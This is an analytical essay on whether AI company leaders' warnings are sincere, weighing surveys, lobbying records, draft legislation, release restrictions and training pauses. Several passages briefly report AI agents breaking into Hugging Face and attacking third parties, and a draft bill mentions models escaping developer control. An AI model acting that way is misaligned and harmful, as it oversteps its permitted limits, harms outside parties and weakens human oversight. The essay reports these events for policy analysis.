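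AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the group invited about 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues to take the 2023 survey, and 2,778 replied, or 15%. Researchers worried about AI risk might have been keener to answer, so the group left risk out of the invitation and paid people to take part. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end. Researchers who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%. This is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the result, but it also means that many of the answers came from people who had barely considered the subject. AI Impacts does not regard the figures as reliable forecasts.

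A less carefully chosen sample can give a very different result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave an average of 50.5% before it began.

Some researchers object to the survey's question about extinction. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He complained that the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction, and that such vague ideas distract from more urgent problems. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers were concerned. The survey can't establish whether AI will kill everyone, but it shows that many people who don't run AI companies think it might.

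Academics benefit when people consider their field important, but they gain far less from a frightening headline than Amodei or Altman might. Alexander also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on modern AI. Hinton, who left Google in 2023, and Bengio both warn of catastrophe. LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried. In a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on frontier AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026).

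These results make it less surprising that a chief executive would believe the warnings. If about half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of disaster, it is reasonable to start by assuming even odds that an AI leader does too, before knowing anything else about that person.

### An old belief and a present motive

The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it was "demonstrably false" to call the fear of extinction a corporate publicity stunt, because the fear is decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic. In the same testimony, recorded by openparliament.ca, he allowed that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. Krueger's distinction is better than Alexander's sweeping conclusion. The early documents are strong evidence against the theory that AI companies invented the danger, but people can still benefit from an old idea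 that they sincerely believe.

Concern about AI's dangers was useful to AI companies from the start. Fear of what Google might do with AI helped bring Musk's money to OpenAI. Amodei says many of Anthropic's hires joined because of its responsible practices, and a company known for taking the danger seriously can recruit talented researchers who would refuse to work for a careless one. A warning from 2015 or 2017 could have been sincere, but we can't assume it was free of self-interest just because the speaker had no company yet.

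People also change their minds. Suppose, as in the illustration, that there is a 91% chance a leader believed the warnings in 2015. If four in five early believers still do, and events have since persuaded half of the early doubters, the chance that this leader believes them now is about 77%. The events of 2026 have probably made belief more common than that, but they have also given the leaders much more to gain or lose by what they say.

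A leader who has sincerely feared AI since 2013 could still want rules that favor his own company, so Alexander is wrong to think that early warnings refute the charge of regulatory capture. Altman had no AI company to protect when he emailed Musk, but he already wanted one. In the email, he both expressed fear of what AI might become in the wrong hands and proposed building it first.

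## What the companies ask of lawmakers and how they lobby

What AI companies ask of lawmakers is good evidence of whether they want rules that would bind them, because a law has to specify which companies it covers, who pays for the tests and who can stop a release, details that an essay can leave open. By this standard OpenAI did badly until 2026, because it asked for licensing in 2023 and then opposed measures that resembled it. Anthropic did better, but in September 2026, while Amodei was publicly calling for a slowdown, his staff were showing Congress a draft bill much weaker than what his essays proposed.

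### OpenAI in Washington and Brussels

When Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, the European Union was already writing the AI Act, the first major law on the technology. The next month, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied to soften it. The draft put strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, and some legislators wanted to include general-purpose models because anyone could use them for such work. OpenAI objected in a paper it sent to European officials in September 2022, writing, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system." The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not class general-purpose models as high-risk, though it gave their developers separate duties.

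Eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the European law but might leave Europe if it couldn't. He withdrew the threat two days later.

These positions don't flatly contradict each other, because GPT-3 was a weak model and Altman wanted licences only for models above a certain level of capability. But the licensing agency OpenAI welcomed was still just an idea, while the European law it resisted was well advanced and would apply to products it was already selling.

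### The letters on California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which gave companies a chance to support a binding safety law. The bill covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train, so it exempted almost every start-up. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut their models down and hire outside auditors.

In July Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. The company wanted the state to punish companies whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, and to do much less to enforce particular precautions beforehand. Legislators made some of these changes. On 21 August Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said Anthropic was not certain.

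OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter of the same date. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that Congress should regulate such risks and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision. He added that leaving the state would not help a company, because the bill covered anyone doing business there. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it."

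Google and Meta opposed the bill too. Musk supported it even though xAI was building computers powerful enough to bring its own models under the law, so his support is better evidence of his intentions than his three-word endorsement of Amodei's essay two years later. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

### Altman's second hearing

OpenAI's preference for federal law is less convincing because it did not then ask Congress for a strict one. In March 2025 it asked the White House to protect AI companies from state laws in return for their voluntary cooperation with the federal government. On 8 May, answering a question from Senator Ted Cruz, Altman said it would be "disastrous" for the United States to copy Europe and make companies get approval before releasing AI.

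Cruz had described the European system as heavy-handed, so the question was a leading one. Still, two years earlier Altman himself had proposed licences and safety standards that models would have to pass. Nobody had since discovered that powerful models were safer than he had feared. But OpenAI's valuation had risen roughly tenfold to $300 billion, the new administration disliked AI regulation, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model close to OpenAI's best. Chinese competition is a serious reason to worry about delays, but it doesn't affect whether a model is dangerous. Altman's change of position followed OpenAI's interests much more closely than any evidence about safety.

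### State laws and the attempts to override them

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. An AI company that operates nationwide has a fair reason to want one set of rules instead of 50, but preemption can also replace strict state laws with a weak federal one, or with nothing. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amodei opposed this in the New York Times, calling it "too blunt an instrument", and asked for a federal transparency standard. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

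California then adopted SB 53, which makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but OpenAI did not and instead asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European rules as complying with California's. The law gives no one the power to block a release, and its largest fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic was also already publishing much of what the law requires, so it sacrificed little by supporting SB 53, though doing so annoyed the White House.

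The European Union's AI Act could restrict the companies far more. It allows the European Commission to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at its recent rate of sales, and to order a model off the market. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that helps companies comply with the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

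New York's RAISE Act began as a stronger bill than California's SB 53. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, she signed a version in December that dropped the ban, cut the fines and was much closer to SB 53. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists RAISE, SB 53 and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, among those Anthropic helped to pass. That somewhat overstates the company's support for RAISE, because its co-founder Jack Clark had worried publicly in June 2025 that the bill's fines could hurt smaller companies.

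Anthropic publicly called for stricter rules as its models became more dangerous, moving from transparency laws in 2025 to binding tests in June 2026. OpenAI's public position had loosened while its models were also growing more capable.

The industry also seems to have weakened a federal review in 2026. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that a draft executive order would have given the government 90 days to examine powerful models before release, but the version Trump signed gave it 30. Craig McDonogh, who runs an advisory firm, attributes the delay in signing to pushback from the industry, including Sacks. This does not show that any of the leaders who later called for a slowdown had asked for the shorter period. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials showed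 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others how the government would vet models, but had no plans to tell the public.

### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI and Anthropic spent little on lobbying in Washington until recently. According to their federal disclosures, OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic spent $280,000, $720,000 and about $3.1 million in those years. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, more than four times as much as the two together. These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on and exclude state lobbying, so they show how much access the companies wanted but not what they asked for.

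Campaign groups are more open about their aims. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged. Its backers included Andreessen's investment firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The group wants a single national policy in place of state laws. The first candidate it chose to oppose was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act. Federal Election Commission filings show that in 2025 Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave the group $25 million and gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump.

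Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want AI safeguards. By then, Meta had committed $65 million to its own groups, which support state candidates friendly to the industry.

Brockman's gifts were personal, so OpenAI can say that it did not fund this campaign. But the public had little reason to think its president's money was unconnected to its interests, and Altman's warnings fit poorly with a campaign against the lawmaker who wrote a safety law. Anthropic's gift matched its public position, but it was also affordable, at about 0.1% of the company's revenue in one quarter of 2026, and it helped candidates who might pass laws Anthropic liked.

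### Research on industry influence

Two studies have looked for patterns in what companies tell regulators, and neither supports the simplest suspicions about them.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested whether companies overwhelm American officials with technical information that nobody else can check. They collected 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, used a language model to extract each comment's cited sources, and sorted these into research, legal documents, government material and websites. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and law. A small cluster of organisations made more than half of all self-citations.

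The study found little sign that companies capture regulators through public comments alone, but it measured what people sent to officials, not what officials did with it. Tran and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Companies that can speak to officials directly may also not need to submit heavily referenced public comments. Anthropic's draft bill, for instance, reached congressional offices privately and would not have appeared in this data.

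European data suggest that business groups sound more worried in their own words than in a questionnaire. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) used 348 submissions to the European Commission's consultation on AI between 2020 and 2021, in which senders rated their concerns from 0 to 5 and also wrote free text. A language model rated the text on the same scale. For business associations, the text scored on average a full point higher than the questionnaire, while for public authorities the gap was smaller or reversed.

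One explanation Batzdorfer and Santagiustina offer for this is that businesses exaggerate their concern to appear responsible, with Anthropic as a recent example, but their data do not show this. The model gave almost the same scores every time it read a text, yet its scores for concern about safety had practically no correlation with the questionnaire answers (0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). It may have measured how prominently a text discussed danger rather than how much the sender feared it. Both the texts and the questionnaire answers went to the Commission, so neither shows what an association said in private, and the consultation ended before ChatGPT existed. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat a company's public tone as a measure of its concern.

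### Hassabis's standards body and OpenAI's September post

Hassabis's proposed standards body would write and run tests for frontier models in areas that matter to national security. He bases it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that American stockbrokers fund and, with few exceptions, must join by law. The Authority can fine or expel them, and a government commission supervises it. Huamani quotes Hassabis as saying that industry should fund the new body because it would need "world-class technical talent" and a great deal of computing power.

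Industry funding need not make the tests lenient. If every frontier company had to pay a fixed levy and none could choose its examiner, an examiner would lose no money by failing a model. The body's power to enforce its decisions is more doubtful. Brokers obey their regulator because the law bars them from trading without its approval, and an AI body would need a similar law before it could stop Google from releasing a model.

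In a September 2026 post by Chris Lehane, OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety requirements, going well beyond what Altman had told Cruz. According to Huamani, these would include common tests, independent assessment, better cybersecurity, incident reports and shared ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI also promised to keep supporting state laws that strengthen "the broader AI safety ecosystem", though it had opposed California's first attempt at such a law and its president was paying to replace state laws with a national policy.

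The measures in Lehane's list would require OpenAI to submit to inspection and pay for much of the work, but the list does not include a power to block a release. Lehane leaves decisions about when development should "slow or stop" to international approaches that do not yet exist.

By then OpenAI had important new evidence, since its own agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. It also had new interests, because the attack had made stricter laws more likely and silence more embarrassing. Both the evidence and the interests favored the change, so it doesn't show which mattered more. OpenAI's earlier move away from licensing is more informative because the safety evidence gave it no reason to make that move.

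### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document signed by Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and, for OpenAI, Brockman. It recommends that companies monitor their models' dangerous abilities, put a dedicated team in charge of safety controls, have an outside auditor check them and set up an independent board committee to oversee the work (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Several of the six companies' practices already met parts of these recommendations.

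The accord is voluntary and refers only vaguely to future laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Each company would pay for its own controls, and no outsider could stop a release. The signatories also declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", almost exactly what Zuckerberg had said two weeks earlier when he rejected a coordinated slowdown. Huang, who had said no new laws were needed, could sign without giving up anything.

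Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks welcomed it as a sign that companies were accepting responsibility. Signing was consistent with Amodei's plan, since the accord recommends outside auditors and does not rule out legislation. But both Amodei and Zuckerberg could sign it, which shows how little it requires.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had given to some congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Independent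 evaluators would examine frontier companies and their models, and the companies could pay the evaluators directly as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The FRONTIER Act would set standards for evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI warned that they would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. A company that pays its evaluator and can switch to a more lenient one the next year has considerable influence over the result, even if the fee doesn't depend on that result.

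Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The court would give no special weight to the department's judgement or the evaluators', and it would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", noted that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

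Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $500 billion in damage, and blocking it would cost its developer and users $3 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, so a court that weighed both sides equally would block it. The draft would explicitly require the court to count only the $3 billion, and the court might also decide that a 2% chance is not an imminent risk.

Both bills would override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, all of which Anthropic said it had helped to pass. Hashim adds that Anthropic's draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so a dangerous model might be harder to stop than under existing law. Anthropic's draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, with better rules on company security and provisions for containment failures and automated AI research.

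Anthropic had a legitimate reason to want a court involved, because the Trump administration had repeatedly quarrelled with it. In June Amodei had asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". But that doesn't explain the bill's weak rules for evaluators. The June proposal said the government should authorise and inspect any private evaluators and hold them to certain standards. Anthropic's spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the company's June framework, but its rules for evaluators were clearly weaker.

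Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft simply put existing ideas into legal language and did not include everything the company wanted. He said some of Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that a draft need not be a company's ideal law, but points out that legislators will treat it as what the company is asking for and start bargaining from there. Within four days, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

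Amodei's explanation in December was that congressional offices had asked for the text, that his team had gone further than it was meant to, and that he had not read the result, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). If so, the draft is weak evidence about his private intentions but stronger evidence about Anthropic as a lobbyist, because a company whose chief executive considers a subject urgent should make sure that its main request to Congress matches his views.

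### The five principles

Amodei's November essay asks for much more than the leaked draft. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five principles for legislation:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
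2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or organisations they license would test every frontier model. The government could block its release, its training or its use inside the company, under a defined procedure.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give them roughly the access an employee has.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** For example, a company might have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
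5. **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The government could also block internal use, so the law would cover the unreleased models that companies use for their own research. Lotz quotes Amodei as wanting any federal bill to be primarily "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could pass stricter laws in most areas. The October draft would have been closer to a ceiling on state laws.

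| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would be exempt | Who could block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Probably the industry | Developers below the frontier | Nobody, unless a law gave the body that power |
| OpenAI's September post | Companies, for their own compliance | Not yet clear | Nobody named in Lehane's list |
| White House accord | Each participating company | Any company that chooses not to take part | Only the company itself |
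| Anthropic's October draft | Companies could pay evaluators directly | Developers below the frontier | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asked |
| Amodei's five principles | Companies for compliance, with testing costs still to settle | Developers below the frontier | The government |

Only the last of these would give officials a direct power to stop Anthropic, and it would restrain the work Anthropic's business depends on most. It is therefore the best evidence in the lobbying record that Amodei would accept rules that hurt the company, though it is easier to endorse a principle than the specific wording of a law.

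The timing is also some reason for caution. In the six weeks between the leak and the essay, safety advocates had attacked the draft, Anthropic had sold its shares, and Democrats had won both houses of Congress. The case for strict evaluators and strong state laws had changed much less. In his December post, which 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) translates in full, Amodei says Anthropic has always sought the strictest rules politically possible. By that account, it asked for more once it could expect to get more. He also admits that the draft's override of state laws was too broad.

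A company risks little by asking for a strict law that nobody expects to pass. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation Congress enacted. In the December post, Amodei says Anthropic will support state and federal bills that fit its principles, or work to amend them. States may test that promise sooner than Congress does, since they can pass laws without the president's signature. The amendments Anthropic seeks will be better evidence of what it wants than its endorsements, as they were with SB 1047.

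## What restraint has cost the companies and which promises they kept

A company that wants AI to slow down can hold back a model or move its engineers to safety work without waiting for Congress. If that is expensive enough, outsiders learn more about what the company wants than they would from an essay or a draft bill. Anthropic and OpenAI both did some of this in 2026. What they gave up was real, but most of it was small compared with their revenue, and outsiders could check only part of it.

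### What makes a sacrifice convincing

The economist Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how a sacrifice can reveal a quality that a person's words can't prove. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but a degree can signal ability if able people find it easier to earn, because it may then be worth the trouble only to them.

A delay can work the same way for an AI company. Suppose a delay would lose a company 12 in sales, but being believed is worth 10 to it because staff, customers and lawmakers would trust it more. An insincere company would end up 2 worse off, so it doesn't delay. A sincere company also values the safety work it can do in the meantime. If that work is worth 8 to it, it ends up 6 better off by delaying. Only the sincere company delays, so outsiders can tell the two apart.

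This works only if the delay is neither too short nor too long.

| Delay | Sales lost | Value of the safety work to a sincere company | Cost to a sincere company | Cost to an insincere company | Who delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 | Both |
| Medium | 12 | 8 | 4 | 12 | Only the sincere company |
| Long | 30 | 15 | 15 | 30 | Neither |

Both companies accept the short delay, because it costs each of them less than 10, and both refuse the long one, so an observer learns nothing from either decision.

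Anthropic sells itself as the careful AI company, so being believed might be worth 15 to it instead of 10. An insincere Anthropic would then accept the medium delay as well.

Outsiders must also be able to verify the delay, since a company that fakes one gives up nothing. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) lists "fakeability" among the things to check in any signal from an AI developer, and argues that a statement of good intentions can't show intent by itself. Rosenstock also warns that signals requiring enough sacrifice to be informative may require too much of a company that has to compete.

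### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic first held back a model in 2022, when it had a version of Claude ready. It released Claude in March 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. In a 2023 report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner treated the delay as a costly signal, because Anthropic could not recover what it lost by waiting. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time and had no obvious interest in praising its rival.

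Many people had concluded that Anthropic would never release a model more capable than its competitors' best. They felt misled in March 2024, when Claude 3 beat GPT-4 on many tests. Anthropic had never published such a promise, so it hadn't broken one, but its earlier restraint was a poor guide to its later releases.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a report on Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model it had built, and said it would not offer the model to the public. According to *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, Anthropic instead gave the model to selected technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers had anything similar.

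Anyone could check this restriction by trying to buy the model. It cost Anthropic about nine weeks of sales to everyone else, until 9 June, when the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with more safeguards.

An insincere company might well have restricted Mythos Preview too. If criminals had used the model to rob a bank, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and probably government action. Large companies could also take the restriction as a sign that the model was worth having, and a developer short of computing power may be glad to serve fewer customers. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) points to a Time article that month on how leading companies were restricting their most capable models, including GPT-Rosalind. Several companies restricting their models at once is better evidence that the models are dangerous than that any one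 company is unusually careful.

### OpenAI's postponed share offering

On 12 September, the day of Amodei's essay, Altman confirmed that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. He said the company had a lot to do, including "meeting this moment" on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) noted in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* that fears of an AI disaster had grown in the preceding days.

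Mathrubhumi's *ഓപ്പൺഎഐ IPO ഈ വർഷമില്ല* (2026), a Malayalam-language report, attributes OpenAI's decision to pause its IPO to safety rather than to its rumoured financial difficulty. The blogger Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Why OpenAI Paused Its IPO*, thinks safety was only part of the reason, and also lists the enormous cost of computing, mounting losses, unstable valuations and growing scrutiny from regulators.

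OpenAI has not sold shares, but it is hard to say what this cost the company. Anthropic raised about $81 billion from its own offering two months later, so OpenAI may have passed up a great deal of money. But it can still sell shares later, and if investors would have paid a poor price in 2026, it lost nothing by waiting.

The postponement also has little to do with the speed of AI, since a private company can train models as fast as a public one. Staying private may make it easier to slow down later, because the company doesn't have to explain itself to public shareholders, but it also lets the company avoid publishing the long account of risks that Anthropic had to give investors. Karpf counted Anthropic's decision to go public against Amodei. By that standard OpenAI deserves some credit for waiting, but not much, because a company with weak finances and no interest in safety would have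 waited too.

### Training pauses and the November steps

Both companies had paused training during the summer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped training its unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, including the one in the British government's test. These pauses are weak evidence of motive, because almost any company would want to know why its models had attacked third parties before training more. Steven Adler called them "a good first step" but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

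The steps Amodei announced on 30 November are more interesting, because he said no incident had prompted them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, describes four:

- Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will wait longer if it is unhappy with its progress on security and alignment.
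- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the programs that detect misuse.
- It is moving more than 100 people, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, to alignment, security and safeguards. Dozens of others had already moved.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

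Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter averaged about $1.3 billion a week. If the new model would have raised that by a tenth, the delay would cost the company roughly $800 million, and more if customers left for a rival in the meantime. Anthropic might reasonably expect increased trust to make up for the loss, particularly as its shares rose on the day of the announcement.

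Outsiders can't easily check the delay, because they don't know when Anthropic had really planned to start. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether it was just a natural gap between training runs. Anthropic might have finished pre-training one group of models and want its computers for the later stages of their training anyway. Another reader replied that somebody inside would expose a fake pause. That is reasonable if the suspicion is of an outright lie, since some of Anthropic's staff have openly criticised the company. But a whistleblower would find it harder to expose an exaggeration, such as a start date that nobody had expected to meet.

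Anthropic may also have delayed the training to protect its models from theft. Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model* records that the next day Anthropic said it had found a way to break a type of encryption that experts had thought safe even from quantum computers, though it added that this had no practical consequences for today's security systems. A company whose models can do such work has a strong reason to protect them, whether it cares about humanity or only about its property.

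The same is true of the staff moves. Security engineers protect the most valuable thing Anthropic owns, and the company had already moved about 150 product engineers to security since April. Alignment researchers also make Claude more reliable for customers. But people who can lead work on new capabilities are scarce, and every rival wants them. Taking several of them off that work is a significant sacrifice, and a company that wanted only good publicity could have moved junior staff instead. Of the company's steps, this one looks least like advertising, though outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for the numbers.

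The pause on releases is much easier to verify. It should reduce misuse, but it does less to slow the race, because Anthropic can keep using an unreleased model in its own research and could even give its researchers the computers that would otherwise have served customers.

### How much time the steps would buy

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposed for the whole industry would delay two milestones. The estimates are medians from very wide ranges.

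| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are generous. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The estimate for the shorter wait assumes that companies keep to it throughout the period of rapid progress. Anthropic has adopted its 14-day wait only "as an experiment", though Amodei says it may grow longer.

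The six-week delay in pre-training does far less, pushing back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days in Lifland's model, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because all other work continues, so researchers can keep improving their methods and start the delayed run in January with better ones.

Lifland's estimates suggest that restraint can be expensive for a company without making anyone much safer. A six-week wait could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars and give the world about two extra days. The 14-day wait would give the world more time, but it would be harder for outsiders to check, because only people at Anthropic can see which model its researchers are using.

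Olle Häggström, who thinks companies should stop racing to superintelligence altogether, makes a cruder calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that Anthropic is six generations of Claude away from losing control, so six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. He also objects that Amodei will adopt the longer wait only if his competitors do. Häggström believes that someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it.

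If American companies are typically two or three months apart, a company in the lead could wait 30 days and probably keep its lead. Amodei would argue that a company waiting 90 days alone might lose its place at the front, but he has not shown that 14 days is the longest Anthropic could wait without falling behind.

The company's speed before it slowed down also matters. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. At that rate, even if all work stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would make about as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92.

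### The models released after the September call

The September endorsements had no visible effect on what the companies released that autumn. Meta, whose chief executive had rejected pacing, introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

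These models were also much better than the ones before. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, and the best score on it had been rising by about 14 points a year. Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, a gain that would have taken about four months at the old rate. Constantin notes that on 29 November, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress, a day before Amodei asked for a speed limit on AI that improves AI. In September, Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, had supported the call to slow down.

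A company needs months to train and test a frontier model, so most of the work behind these releases probably came before Amodei's essay. A slowdown that began in September might not show up in releases until 2027. No one had promised to stop releasing models, and the leaders who endorsed pacing wanted their rivals to slow down too.

But the companies could have held back finished models for a few weeks without slowing their research much. Anthropic did eventually pause general releases, but it announced the pause three weeks after Fable 5.2 came out. The releases are equally consistent with insincere companies and with sincere ones that won't move first.

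### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on testing, security and public information. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024, but Musk's xAI had not.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company ran a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They gave each of the 16 companies a point for every indicator supported by evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83%), while Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Meta 67%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

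These scores measure what a company has published, which may differ from what it has done. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis, so a company that kept a promise without publicizing it got no credit. They gave points for positive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted those steps. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically got the points for the commitment to label such material as AI-generated.

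The scoring also required a lot of judgement. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed 76% of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. The whole group then settled the disagreements between the two researchers.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The paper gives their average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right, because eleven companies scored zero and the other five could have earned at most two of the three available points each, for an average of at most 21%.

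Every company reported what its models could do, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and no company did enough to help citizens understand the technology. Companies seem to keep a promise more readily when it also helps their business. None of the eight commitments involved slowing down, so even a company that kept all eight would not have shown that it was willing to do so.

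### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI made a more expensive promise in the same month. It announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It said it would give this work 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

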